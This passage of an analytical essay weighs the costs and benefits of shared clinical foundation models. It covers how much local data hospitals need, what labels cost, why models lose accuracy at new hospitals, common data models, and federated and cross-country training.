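If 1% of patients have the outcome, a raw prediction of 0.50 becomes 0.01. The correction works only if the hospital knows *b*, which requires a representative sample of its patients.

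### When to adapt and when to pretrain locally

Guo and colleagues repeated both kinds of pretraining on portions of each site's records to find how much local data a hospital needs before it can do without Stanford's model. For comparison, the frozen Stanford model scored 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston.

| Share of local records | SickKids: from scratch | SickKids: continued | Boston: from scratch | Boston: continued |
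|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.794 | 0.879 | 0.762 | 0.828 |
| 1% | 0.837 | 0.876 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 80% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.845 | 0.848 |

With very few records, a model trained from scratch was much worse than the frozen one. At SickKids the local model had a significant lead over the frozen one only with 80% of the data. In Boston the lead first became significant at 40%, lost significance at 80% and regained it with the full dataset, which suggests these comparisons are noisy.

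Percentages are not much help to another hospital, and patient numbers are misleading too. A SickKids patient had about 60 recorded events on average and a Boston patient about 620. Counting events makes the two sites look more alike. The local model's average overtook the frozen model's somewhere between 10 and 20 million events in Toronto, and between about 2 and 9 million in Boston. A rough rule follows:

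- With fewer than about 2 million events, a hospital should use the shared model. Continued pretraining on so little data added almost nothing.
- Between 2 and 20 million events, the choice between frozen use and a new local model is close, and continued pretraining is at least as good as either.
- Above 20 million events, frozen use leaves accuracy behind. That is about 32,000 patients with records as dense as Boston's, or 320,000 with records like those at SickKids.

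At every size, continued pretraining was not significantly worse than training from scratch on the same records. A hospital that can pretrain therefore has little reason, on accuracy grounds, to ignore an available shared model. It might still prefer its own model to control the vocabulary or the terms of use. For common outcomes such as long stays, a gradient boosting model is also worth trying, since it is quick to fit and may perform better.

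The claim that continued pretraining needs 60 to 90% less patient data comes from the same experiment. The adapted model no longer differed significantly from a fully trained local model once it had 10% of the Toronto records or 40% of the Boston ones. But a difference that is not significant can still be real. With 10% of the SickKids records, the adapted model scored 0.887, compared with 0.900 for the local model. It needed 40% to get within 0.002. So a saving of around 60% looks safe at both sites, while a 90% saving means accepting a small loss in performance.

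Continued pretraining also took 70% less time than training from scratch in Toronto and 58% less in Boston. The team used no more than four Nvidia V100 chips, a type that dates from 2017, so computing was hardly an obstacle even for training from scratch. It has since become less of one. In *PORTER*, a follow-up on SickKids data, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with about 115 million parameters on 220 million events, using a single newer chip. They estimated that this took about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which an Nvidia H100 could finish in about three hours at a tenth of its rated speed. In the break-even formula, most of the cost of pretraining a model of this size must therefore come from staff and preparing records. That weakens the economic case for sharing among large hospitals, which already have the staff and prepared records, and leaves it stronger for small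 ones.

### What the study did not measure

Guo and colleagues conclude that adapting a shared model gives "improved prediction performance at less cost". They measured performance, but they show lower cost only indirectly, through fewer labels, fewer patients and shorter training runs. As evidence that bespoke models are expensive, they cite the Duke kidney study, but Duke did not build the model in that study. Their comparison also excludes the expense of preparing records, because they had already translated both datasets into the common data model, using ready-made code for Boston's. A year earlier, Wornow and colleagues had proposed measuring savings directly, by counting the dollars or hours of labelling that a base model saves and the staff time saved when teams build later models on top of it. They warned that the staff time would be hard to measure because it requires the cooperation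 of a hospital's business, clinical and IT departments.

Better ranking does not necessarily help patients either. The adapted model's AUROC for hyponatraemia at SickKids was 0.957. A model with that score might catch four-fifths of the cases while wrongly flagging one in twenty of the other children. In the SickKids group, that would mean about 74 correct alerts and 1,900 false ones. This could be worthwhile if the response to an alert is to repeat a blood test, but not if it is a specialist's visit. Wornow and colleagues made the same objection to AUROC in general and recommended measuring accuracy among the few patients staff have time to see.

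The team did not examine fairness. SickKids does not routinely record race, so a comparison by race would have been possible only in Boston, where 12% of the patients were Black. The omission is more serious for a shared model than for a site-specific one, because a base model that underestimated risk for one group could pass that error on to every task head at every hospital using it.

The study split patients into training and test sets at random, not chronologically, so the main results don't show how the models' performance would change over time. The study also covers only two sites and one base model, and several of its authors helped build that model, so tests by other teams are especially important.

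### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

*Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, a study by researchers in Pavia, Italy, is the closest thing to an independent replication, though it covers frozen use only. The researchers ran CLMBR-T-base on 81,371 admissions to predict length of stay in days. The best model using Stanford's summaries reached an R² (the share of variation in log-transformed length of stay that a model explains) of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for the best model using code counts. The typical error was 3.0 days, against 3.1 or 3.2 for the count models, and the researchers consider all these errors too large for clinical use. When they trained on admissions before 2019 and tested on those after 2020, the gap in R² widened to 0.65 against 0.608, which is some evidence that the base model loses less accuracy over time.

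The Stanford summaries' overall lead came from patients with one admission, for whom they scored 0.797 against 0.726 for the count models. For patients with several admissions, they scored lower than the count models, 0.618 against 0.679. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model of patient histories. A short context window might explain part of the result, and the researchers offer other explanations that they call speculative. The count models could also use codes from earlier admissions only if those codes had a match in Stanford's vocabulary. A truly bespoke model would not have this restriction, and without it the overall lead of 0.02 could shrink or vanish.

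Frozen base models have done worse in intensive care. *Clin-JEPA* compares CLMBR-T-base with a newer model pretrained on about one-fortieth as many patients. The Stanford model scored average AUROCs of 0.793, 0.753 and 0.838 on three benchmarks, while the newer model scored 0.838, 0.817 and 0.868. The Stanford model trailed even though it had each patient's full earlier record and the newer model had only the first 24 hours in intensive care. Much of the data from intensive care consists of vital signs and drug infusions, few of which have a code in Stanford's vocabulary. The *PORTER* experiments likewise found that a SickKids base model, frozen and moved to the Boston data, averaged 0.810 over 36 tasks, well below the 0.848 of a base model trained there.

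Adapting models with local data has worked better. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes an intensive-care model tested on three external datasets. After fine-tuning on 30% of the local data, it beat models trained from scratch on all of the local data, except on eICU. That dataset has about 139,000 patients from many hospitals, so this may be another case where plentiful data made a shared model less necessary. The shared model performed poorly before any local training, and fine-tuning raised its AUROC by 0.20 to 0.25 on average.

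Base models have a mixed record against gradient boosting, even where developers pretrain on their own patients. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) reports results from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, where a base model trained to predict the next event beat boosting on readmission (0.760 to 0.732), long stays (0.842 to 0.773), mortality (0.938 to 0.875) and fatty liver disease (0.713 to 0.681). It lost on stroke (0.849 to 0.872), heart attack (0.821 to 0.833) and coeliac disease (0.624 to 0.650), though the last two differences are within the margin of error. Boosting had won on long stays at SickKids, so neither method is better at that task everywhere. A variant that also learned when events would happen did better than the next-event model on all seven tasks and lost to boosting only on stroke, so the design of the pretraining evidently matters as well as the amount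 of data.

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful check on the rule about local data. The researchers trained base models on intensive-care stays from three US health systems, separately and together. Where the systems had plenty of their own records, a local base model averaged 0.810 and one trained on the pooled records averaged 0.816, despite having several times as much data. Models that drew on all three systems helped most at hospitals with few records, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. The Boston base model began to catch up with Stanford's at a similar point, with about 1% of its records, or 2,900 patients.

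## What labels cost and when a base model saves them

The third premise in the case for sharing is that adapting a base model takes fewer labels than training a bespoke one. The Toronto and Boston results support this, at least for a hospital that continues pretraining on its own records. But needing fewer labels saves money only if labels are expensive, and they range from almost free to requiring two hours of radiologists' time.

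### Three kinds of label

A program can compute some labels from the patient record. To label severe low sodium at SickKids, for example, a query looks for a blood sodium result below 125 mmol/L later in the stay. An engineer has to write and check the query, but running it on 37,960 admissions costs hardly more than running it on 100. All eight tasks that Guo and colleagues tested had labels that could be computed this way, so no hospital saved money by needing fewer of them. The results instead indicate how much labelling a hospital might avoid on a task whose labels are harder to produce.

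Other labels can be found only by reading staff notes, so their price depends on how much there is to read. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, research assistants needed 2.5 minutes to decide from one admission note whether a patient had come from a long-term care home. At wages of $15 to $20 an hour, that is $0.63 to $0.83 per note. Whole charts take longer. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, which concerns an allergic disease of the esophagus, reports that a trained clinician needs 15 to 20 minutes to review each record. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 patients, or 46 minutes per patient. If the clinician costs $60 an hour and the surgeon $150, a label costs $15 to $20 from the clinician and about $115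 from the surgeon.

The third kind of label requires an expert to mark an image. In the Calgary stroke costing by Idoko and colleagues, labelling accounts for CAD 16.28 of the CAD 25.22 that each training scan costs. The labelling figure is based on 22 minutes of a radiologist's time at only CAD 44.61 an hour. At CAD 200 an hour, the same label would cost CAD 73.

Outlining a structure in three dimensions takes longer still, because the radiologist has to trace it through many slices. In *Merlin Plus*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a radiologist on 20 CT scans. Outlining by hand took 16 minutes when the tumours were up to 2 cm and 52 minutes when they were larger. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) gives 30 to 60 minutes for each organ in a scan.

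One expert's label may not be enough. Bassi and colleagues compared two radiologists' outlines of the same tumours using the Dice score, which is 100 when the outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The average was 53, so a hospital that wanted a dependable label would have to pay for a second or third reader.

Wages also understate how hard labels are to get. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), who worked with two ophthalmologists at a Seoul hospital to mark diabetic damage on eye photographs, argue in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* that the real limit is the doctors' availability, since clinical duties come first. They also note that researchers rarely publish labelling times, so the figures here come from a small and probably unrepresentative set of projects.

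### Finding the rare cases

The figure of 128 labelled examples in the 2024 study's best-known result counts only the examples used for training, not the charts somebody would have to read to find them.

A balanced set of 128 examples contains 64 positive cases. If a share *r* of admissions has the outcome, a reader who picks charts at random must read about 64 / *r* of them to find that many. The table applies this to five of the SickKids outcomes, as if each had to be labeled by chart review, at 15 minutes per chart.

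| Outcome | Cases among 37,960 admissions | Charts to read for 64 cases | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 7 days or more | 6,115 | 397 | 99 |
| Readmission in 30 days | 2,275 | 1,068 | 267 |
| Severe anaemia | 1,073 | 2,264 | 566 |
| Death in hospital | 216 | 11,247 | 2,812 |
| Severe low sodium | 92 | 26,407 | 6,602 |

The last row is worse than it looks because the SickKids training set, 70% of the admissions or about 26,600, held only about 64 patients with severe low sodium. A training sample of 128 would have included practically every positive case the hospital had. If the label had required chart review, finding those cases would have meant reading the whole training set, just as the bespoke model required, so using "less than 1% of the labels" would have saved no chart review.

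Hospitals can avoid most of this reading if they have a quick way to pick out likely positives, such as a diagnosis code or a search for certain words in the notes. If the search produced a group in which one patient in ten had the outcome, the reader would find 64 cases in 640 charts, which would take 160 hours. But the model would then learn only from cases the search can find. Patients whose doctors described the problem in unusual words, or never coded it, would be missing from the training data, and they may be the patients a prediction would have helped most.

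### Labels for checking the model

Guo and colleagues kept their validation sets at full size. They acknowledge that they did not explore how to divide a limited supply of labels between training and validation, and that this may affect their results. A hospital with only 128 labels in total that used some of them for tuning would probably get a less accurate model than theirs.

Pretraining cannot replace evaluation labels. A base model may improve the predictions, but a hospital can learn how often they are right only by comparing them with known answers for its own patients. The Michigan researchers had labelled their own patients' stays, so they could show that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases.

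Simple statistics determine how many labels this takes. Suppose a model catches 80% of the positive cases in a test set with *n* positives. The 95% margin of error on that figure is roughly

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

If a model detects 80% of the positive cases in a test set with only 20 positives, its true detection rate could be between about 62% and 98%, which is too wide a range to decide whether the model is safe. With 100 positives, the range narrows to between 72% and 88%. If 5% of patients have the outcome, finding 100 positives means labelling about 2,000 patients. The test patients should also be a random sample, because a set gathered with a keyword search would leave out the cases that the search misses.

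### Fewer labels in imaging

Since expert marking is so expensive, imaging should be where label efficiency is worth most. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, tried to forecast the labels a chest X-ray task needs. They fitted task heads for 21 findings on top of four frozen image models, using between 5 and 1,000 positive cases and five negatives for each positive. Three of the models were base models pretrained on medical images. The fourth, ResNet-50, had learned from everyday photographs. They then fitted the curve

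AUROC(*n*) = α − β / *n*^γ

where *n* is the number of positive cases and α is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as *n* grows. From results with at most 50 positives, they forecast how many a model would need to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

For scarring of the lungs, the best base model, XraySigLIP, was forecast to need 8 positive cases to reach 0.90, and ResNet-50 was forecast to need 2,545. But even with all the training data, XraySigLIP reached 0.90 on only 12 of the 20 findings reported for it. On broken collarbones it scored 0.73, and the forecast was more than a million cases. The forecasts can also be wrong. For collapsed lung tissue, the curve predicted that 67 positives would be enough, but the model scored 0.81 with all the available data. The comparison with ResNet-50 also favors the base models, because a hospital building its own model would train the whole network instead of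 leaving ResNet-50 frozen.

*Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compares base models for heart tracings with a stronger baseline, a good conventionally trained model. When that model had 250 to 1,000 labels, three base models matched its accuracy with 11% to 62% as many. The savings are real but much smaller than the 99% suggested by the hospital-records result.

The saving depends on the task, as results on brain scans show. In *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained BrainFedFM on 164,707 scans. They adapted it to 20 datasets, including 11 for classifying scans (by diagnosis, for example) and 5 for outlining tumours, lesions or brain tissue. They then repeated the adaptation with half and a quarter of the labelled data, keeping the test patients the same. The table gives average balanced accuracy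 for classification (the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes) and average Dice scores for outlining. The from-scratch figures for the two smaller label sets are calculated from the percentage gains the paper reports.

| Labels used | Classification: from scratch | Classification: BrainFedFM | Outlining: from scratch | Outlining: BrainFedFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.8 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
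| Half | 49.4 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| A quarter | 45.6 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |

For classification, BrainFedFM with a quarter of the labels did slightly better than the from-scratch model with all of them, so pretraining could replace three-quarters of the labels. However, an average of 61.5 is still too low for most clinical uses. For outlining, BrainFedFM with half the labels scored below the from-scratch model with all of them. It also lost its lead over other base models, since a publicly released one scored 61.6 with a quarter of the labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that outlining depends more on precise boundaries, which a model has to learn from the marked scans.

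In this experiment, pretraining replaced diagnosis labels more successfully than outlines, which complicates the economic argument because outlines are more expensive. A diagnosis is one answer per scan and is often already in the record, whereas an outline can take a radiologist most of an hour.

Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, found a similarly modest gain with far more data. They pretrained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans and compared their models with nnU-Net, a program that configures a network for each dataset and trains it from scratch. Over 34 outlining datasets, the new model beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points, while none of the earlier base models beat it. With only ten labelled cases, pretraining added about 3 points over training from scratch. A hospital might get the same improvement more simply by having a radiologist outline ten more large tumours, which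 would take under nine hours. Pretraining helped classification more for one design, adding 8.3 AUROC points (hundredths of an AUROC), but made the other design worse than training from scratch.

Hospitals can also save labels by choosing images more carefully. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis*, built a system that picks the most informative ultrasound images for radiologists to label. They estimate that it cuts labeling work by 24% to 84% compared with choosing images at random, for the same accuracy. The estimate comes from a model of annotation effort, in a study with six radiologists. The method worked with both a standard network and an ultrasound base model, so a hospital could combine the two savings. But better selection leaves fewer labels for a base model to save.

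### Labels written by AI

Large language models now offer a more direct way to cut the cost of chart labels, because they can read the notes. In the care-home study, a language model did the research assistants' job for $0.03 per note. The breast cancer team needed about 96 physician hours for 1,734 patients, or 3.3 minutes each, plus about $260 in computing charges. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, used GPT-5.3 Chat to mark which findings a radiology report rules out, at about $0.018 per report. They calculate that the model is cheaper than an expert whose hourly wage is above a break-even point of $0.64 to $1.50.

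AI labels are somewhat worse than human ones. Weng and colleagues trained smaller models on each kind and compared their F1, a score of up to 1 that reflects both missed findings and false alarms. The models trained on human labels scored 0.042 higher with small training sets and 0.022 higher with large ones. A hospital could accept that gap for many purposes, especially as it can buy thousands of AI labels for the price of a few dozen human ones.

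Harder questions still need a clinician. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three junior doctors and a medical student extracted facts from patients' records. By hand, they took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient and got 68% of the values right. When they corrected a language model's drafts, they took 3.6 minutes and got 89% right. The model alone got about 69% right on a somewhat different set of variables, and it did worst on facts that required clinical judgement or were scattered across several notes. The human readers agreed with one another only 70% of the time, so manual review was a weaker standard than one would expect from its price.

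AI drafts speed up some image labelling but not all of it. They cut Bassi and colleagues' outlining times from 16 minutes to 3 for small tumours and from 52 to 18 for larger ones. *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)* reports that correcting AI outlines of liver vessels still took a junior radiologist 1.5 hours per case and a senior radiologist half an hour. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on 36 eye photographs, drafts saved the ophthalmologists no significant time but helped them find more lesions.

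AI labels save the least work in evaluation. If a hospital tested a model against unchecked AI labels, it would measure how well the model agreed with another model, including the other model's mistakes. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted the labels from radiology reports, and three specialist radiologists then checked each X-ray independently.

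### A bill for one chart-reviewed task

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a complication that only a chart reader can confirm and that 10% of eligible patients have. Each chart takes a clinician 20 minutes at $60 an hour, so a label costs $20. The bespoke model needs 2,000 training charts and the base model needs 500. This fourfold reduction is within the range for heart tracings and smaller than in the SickKids results, but some base models have saved less. Guo and colleagues point out that Med-BERT, an earlier base model for coded records, needed 200 to 1,000 examples per task to beat a simple regression. For either model, a clinician reads another 1,000 charts for evaluation, which should yield about 100 positives.

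The second and third rows of the table include a language model at $0.80 per chart, the upper figure in the gullet disease study, plus $4,200 for 70 hours of setup. In the second row, clinicians correct the draft training labels in 38% of the usual time, as in the bowel disease study, so each of these labels costs about $8.50. In the third row, nobody checks the training labels.

| How the hospital labels its training charts | Bespoke model | Base model | Saving |
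|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read every chart | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Clinicians correct AI drafts | $41,200 | $28,450 | $12,750 |
| AI labels alone | $25,800 | $24,600 | $1,200 |

Even when clinicians read every chart, the base model cuts the number of training labels by three-quarters but the labeling bill only by half, because the evaluation charts cost $20,000 either way. The earlier break-even example assumed that adapting a base model costs $100,000 less than building a bespoke one. Savings on labels account for less than a third of that difference for this task, and almost none of it for a computed label. The rest would have to come from savings on other work, such as designing the model's inputs.

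AI labels therefore considerably weaken the third premise for tasks whose answers are in the notes. The $1,200 in the last row buys 20 hours of the clinician's time, and fitting and checking the base model could easily cost that much. The premise holds better where reading charts requires a specialist and AI drafts are unreliable. At the breast surgeons' assumed $115 per chart, reading 1,500 fewer charts would save $172,500.

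In theory, a base model saves the most when the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients had the complication, a hospital that read charts at random would need ten times as many to find the same number of cases, and labeling would cost $600,000 for the bespoke model and $300,000 for the base model. Few hospitals would pay either amount, so a cheap way of finding likely cases would matter more than the choice of model.

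## Why models lose accuracy when moved between hospitals

The second premise in the case for sharing is that a model pretrained once captures what hospitals have in common. Imported models usually do somewhat worse than local ones, however, which suggests that they miss something that matters at the new hospital. This difference in performance is the cross-site penalty. If a model trained on a hospital's own records has an AUROC of 0.80 and the same kind of model trained elsewhere has 0.75, the penalty is 0.05.

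### Where the penalty comes from

Hospitals treat different patients. In the 2024 test of the Stanford model, Guo and colleagues found that six of the eight outcomes were more common in Boston than at SickKids in Toronto, by factors of 1.3 to 6. In Boston, 3.6% of the patients died in hospital, compared with 0.6% in Toronto. A model fitted to Boston's rates would probably overestimate the risks of Toronto's children until somebody recalibrated it.

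This kind of gap does not necessarily mean the model is bad. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a test in which several hospitals took turns as the outside site, and the researchers rated each outside patient by similarity to the patients in the development data. In every setting, prediction error was higher for less similar patients. A hospital that looked only at a model's overall score could therefore reject one that would work well for many of its patients.

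Hospitals also care for similar patients in different ways. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, for everyone with chest pain, while doctors at another order it only when they suspect a heart attack. At the second hospital the order is a warning sign, so a model trained there would raise too many alarms at the first hospital. Base models are vulnerable to this problem because they learn in pretraining to predict what staff will do next as well as how an illness will develop.

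Coding also differs, even within one hospital. SickKids keeps a research copy of its records in the OMOP format, which has 15,516 clinical concepts, while its own naming system has 105,551. When Guo and colleagues wrote a description of every event under each system for the *PORTER* experiments, the two lists shared only two descriptions. A model developed on the research copy could therefore fail on live data from the same wards.

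Finally, some codes are missing from a model's vocabulary. The Stanford model drops them. In the 2024 study, it processed 50.9% fewer coded events at SickKids than a local base model did, and 30.9% fewer in Boston.

The dropped events probably explain only a small part of the penalty. The frozen Stanford model trailed the local base model by about the same margin at both hospitals, even though it dropped more events at one of them. Continued pretraining closed the gap, although the adapted model still processed the same reduced set of events. Much of the penalty must have come from patterns specific to Stanford, which further training could correct. Many of the dropped events presumably repeated information in other codes.

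The *PORTER* experiments come closer to separating the causes. Most base models look up each code in a fixed list. PORTER instead passes the written description of an event, such as "Measurement: potassium", through a text encoder, a small language model that gives phrases with similar meanings similar numbers. It handles laboratory values separately, by their position in the hospital's own normal range, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. If the range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a result of 6.5 becomes (6.5 − 3.5) / 1.5 = 2.

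Guo and colleagues pretrained PORTER on SickKids records with OMOP names, then tested it on the same patients under the hospital's own names. The labels, dates and events stayed the same. PORTER averaged 0.848 over 74 tasks, compared with 0.873 for a model trained on the hospital's own names from the start, so the change in naming alone lowered the score by 0.025. When the team replaced the text encoder with random numbers for each description, the score fell to 0.780. With the OMOP names, however, random numbers did almost as well as the text encoder (0.879 against 0.884). Inside one hospital, a code can be an arbitrary label as long as staff use it consistently, but its meaning matters when the model moves.

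A fixed-vocabulary model from SickKids dropped 69% of the events in Boston, partly because each of its codes combined a test with a range of values, and many of the Boston combinations were not in its vocabulary. PORTER, which could use every event, scored 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the fixed-vocabulary model and 0.848 for one pretrained in Boston. Recovering the lost events therefore closed about a third of the gap. The remaining 0.025 reflects differences in patients and routines, and anything the text encoder failed to match.

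### Common data models and what they cost

A common data model makes a base model reusable across hospitals by standardizing the form of its inputs. OMOP fixes both the structure of the records (which table and column hold each fact) and the vocabulary (which standard code stands for it). One laboratory might store a potassium result under "K+ SER" and another under "LAB0417", but after translation both have the same code, so a model from either hospital can process them.

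Hospitals have to convert their records themselves. Voss, Blacketer and colleagues (2023), in *European Health Data & Evidence Network*, followed 25 organisations in 11 countries that received money to convert their records to OMOP during the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly all with help from specialists. Among the 21 they analysed, conversion took a median of 358 days and ranged from 172 to 622.

The teams spent much of that time waiting. At 13 of the 21 organisations, nobody expected to spend more than 16 hours a week on the project. One organisation needed over six months to get ethics approval, and another started with only physicians on its team and made little progress until a technical expert joined.

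The hardest step was matching local codes to standard ones, which 11 of the 21 organisations named as a challenge. The median organisation used seven coding systems, about half of which had no ready-made mapping, and its staff had to match 59% of the vocabulary themselves. One organisation had no mapping to do because it planned to adopt the same record system as another participant and could reuse that participant's work. Hospitals that run the same software could perhaps share this work.

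The labour can be modest when the data are already well organised. According to *Transformation and Evaluation of the MIMIC Database*, a data engineer and an intensive-care doctor converted the Boston research dataset in 500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $50,000, a third of the $150,000 for preparing records in the earlier break-even example. If 50 sites shared the model, this would cut the break-even from 2.5 tasks to 1.5. A working hospital would probably pay more, because its records are messier than a published dataset and it has to keep the mapping up to date.

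Translation also loses information. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* reports the conversion of 1.1 billion rows of British records. The mapping covered over 97% of diagnosis events and 93% of drug events, but only 54% of the events in one large group of laboratory results. A base model would lack nearly half of those results, a serious loss for a task like predicting severe anaemia.

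### Three health systems in one format

A shared format removes the differences in coding, so the remaining loss of accuracy must come mainly from differences in patients and care. Burkhart and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on 122,251 intensive-care stays: 22,000 from the University of Chicago, about 65,800 from Northwestern Medicine, also in Chicago, and about 34,500 from the Boston dataset. Experts had already mapped all three to a common format for intensive care. The team pretrained a separate base model with 77 million parameters at each site. Each model used the first 24 hours of a stay to predict 12 later outcomes, including death, mechanical ventilation and dangerously high potassium.

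The table gives average AUROCs. Each model has three results at its own site and six at sites it moved to. The last column is for a model trained on all three sites' combined records.

| Model | Own site | Moved to another site | Penalty | All sites' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.776 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.795 |
| Base model, one pass through the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.800 |
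| Base model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.816 |

Gradient boosting lost three times as much accuracy in transfer as the fully trained base model. This is the best direct evidence for the second premise, although the comparison may favour the base model. Burkhart and colleagues appear to have fitted the base model's task heads on labelled stays from the receiving site, whereas the boosting model came from another hospital already trained. Those local labels might explain part of the base model's smaller loss. A hospital using a base model would fit the task heads locally anyway, but it would still have to gather the labels.

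A hospital with plenty of data would also compare the imported base model with boosting trained on its own records. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.785 for the base model and 0.793 for local boosting. Local boosting had a clearly higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.345 versus 0.315), a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily when outcomes are rare.

The pooled results weaken the argument for collecting records from more hospitals. Training on all three sites' records raised the five-pass base model's AUROC by only 0.004 at the University of Chicago, 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 in Boston. These gains are smaller than the margin of error on each score, about 0.01. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that other hospitals' records can be redundant for a particular site, or even conflict with its patterns.

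Pooling was more useful for sites with few records. The team repeated the local training with smaller and smaller samples and compared each resulting model with one trained only at the other two sites. The outside model generally performed better at the smallest sample sizes. Local models matched it at about 3,000 training examples, though that number varied by site and measure.

### Training together without exchanging records

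Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling records as Burkhart and colleagues did. Federated training is a way around this, in which the sites exchange model parameters and the records stay where they are. A round has four steps:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same copy of the model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on a portion of its own records. With ten rounds in total, it uses a tenth of the records in each.
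3. Each hospital sends its updated parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result to start the next round.

Suppose one parameter comes back as 0.20 from Chicago, 0.30 from Northwestern and 0.10 from Boston. Weighted by each hospital's share of stays (18%, 54% and 28%), the new shared value is 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.54 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.10, or about 0.23. The server repeats this for all 77 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each hospital sends about 300 megabytes per round, which any hospital network can handle.

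A single round, in which each site trained to the end and the server averaged once, gave a mean AUROC of 0.767. Five rounds gave 0.779, and both 10 and 50 rounds gave 0.781, so the hospitals would not have to communicate often. FedAdam, a more elaborate way of combining the updates, did far worse than averaging, scoring 0.13 to 0.17 below the pooled model.

Burkhart and colleagues conclude that federated training preserves most of the pooled model's performance. This is true of the total score but not of the gain over local training. Under the same one-pass training, the local models averaged 0.787, the pooled model scored 0.800, and the federated model scored 0.781, slightly below the local average. A hospital with a full set of records would have gained nothing by taking part, but would still have paid to translate its records into the common format. A newcomer with a few hundred stays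 would have gained a better model than it could train itself.

### From Taiwan to the United States

Moving a model between countries should show more clearly which of its knowledge transfers. Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, pretrained models on insurance records from 3.98 million patients in Taiwan and transferred them to American data. Each model learned from Taiwanese patients with a known outcome, such as a first heart attack, so each task needed its own model. Zhang mapped American codes without a direct Taiwanese equivalent to the closest match in meaning, if one was close enough.

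Zhang measured accuracy mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is low for rare outcomes even when the model is useful. The next table shows results on a public benchmark of Stanford patients, with 16 positive and 16 negative labelled examples for training. The comparison column gives the best published score among four other methods, including the earlier Stanford base model, which was pretrained at the same hospital.

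| Task | Best published | Pretrained in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| Lupus | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| High cholesterol or other blood fats | 0.183 | 0.234 |
| High blood pressure | 0.224 | 0.266 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.337 | 0.355 |
| Readmission in 30 days | 0.297 | 0.243 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.181 | 0.090 |

The Taiwanese models performed best on all five diseases but did poorly on readmission and intensive care. Zhang's explanation is that disease risk depends on biology that patients in both countries share, while admissions depend on local practice and the supply of beds. The experiments do not test this directly. The difference may also arise because the Taiwanese records consist of diagnoses, procedures and drugs, so the models never learned from the laboratory values and vital signs that often precede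 a transfer to intensive care.

The Taiwanese models' advantage on diseases also shrank as labels accumulated. With all the available labels, they still led on heart attack, blood fats and blood pressure, but scored lower on pancreatic cancer (0.305 against 0.472) and lupus (0.093 against 0.179). They had a head start over the other methods because they had already learned from Taiwanese labels for the same disease.

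On the Boston data, Zhang compared pretraining on Taiwanese patients with pretraining on Boston patients. Taiwanese pretraining achieved 73% of Boston pretraining's improvement over no pretraining for predicting death within 90 days, and 65% for predicting long stays. Transfer for long stays thus falls somewhere between transfer for disease and for intensive-care admission. This fits the Italian results in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, where the frozen Stanford model predicted length of stay slightly better than code counts. Length of stay depends on both the illness and the hospital's discharge habits.

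Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined Taiwanese and American records in one base model, EHR-FM, in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*. Their work is not fully independent of Zhang's, because one of them gave Zhang guidance and both studies used the same Taiwanese database. To unify the codes, they first used official conversion tables, then a commercial language model that proposed the closest standard code for each local code and rated its confidence in each match. Paracetamol, for example, had one code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in the Taiwanese data. If such mappings are reliable, they would remove much of the manual work that Voss and colleagues describe.

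One experiment measured how useful foreign records are by pretraining the same model on three data mixtures of equal length and testing each version on American patients, averaging results over 11 chronic diseases.

| Pretraining data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| 6 billion codes from Taiwan | 0.898 |
| 100 million codes from the US, repeated 60 times | 0.910 |
| 100 million US codes repeated 30 times, plus 3 billion from Taiwan | 0.912 |

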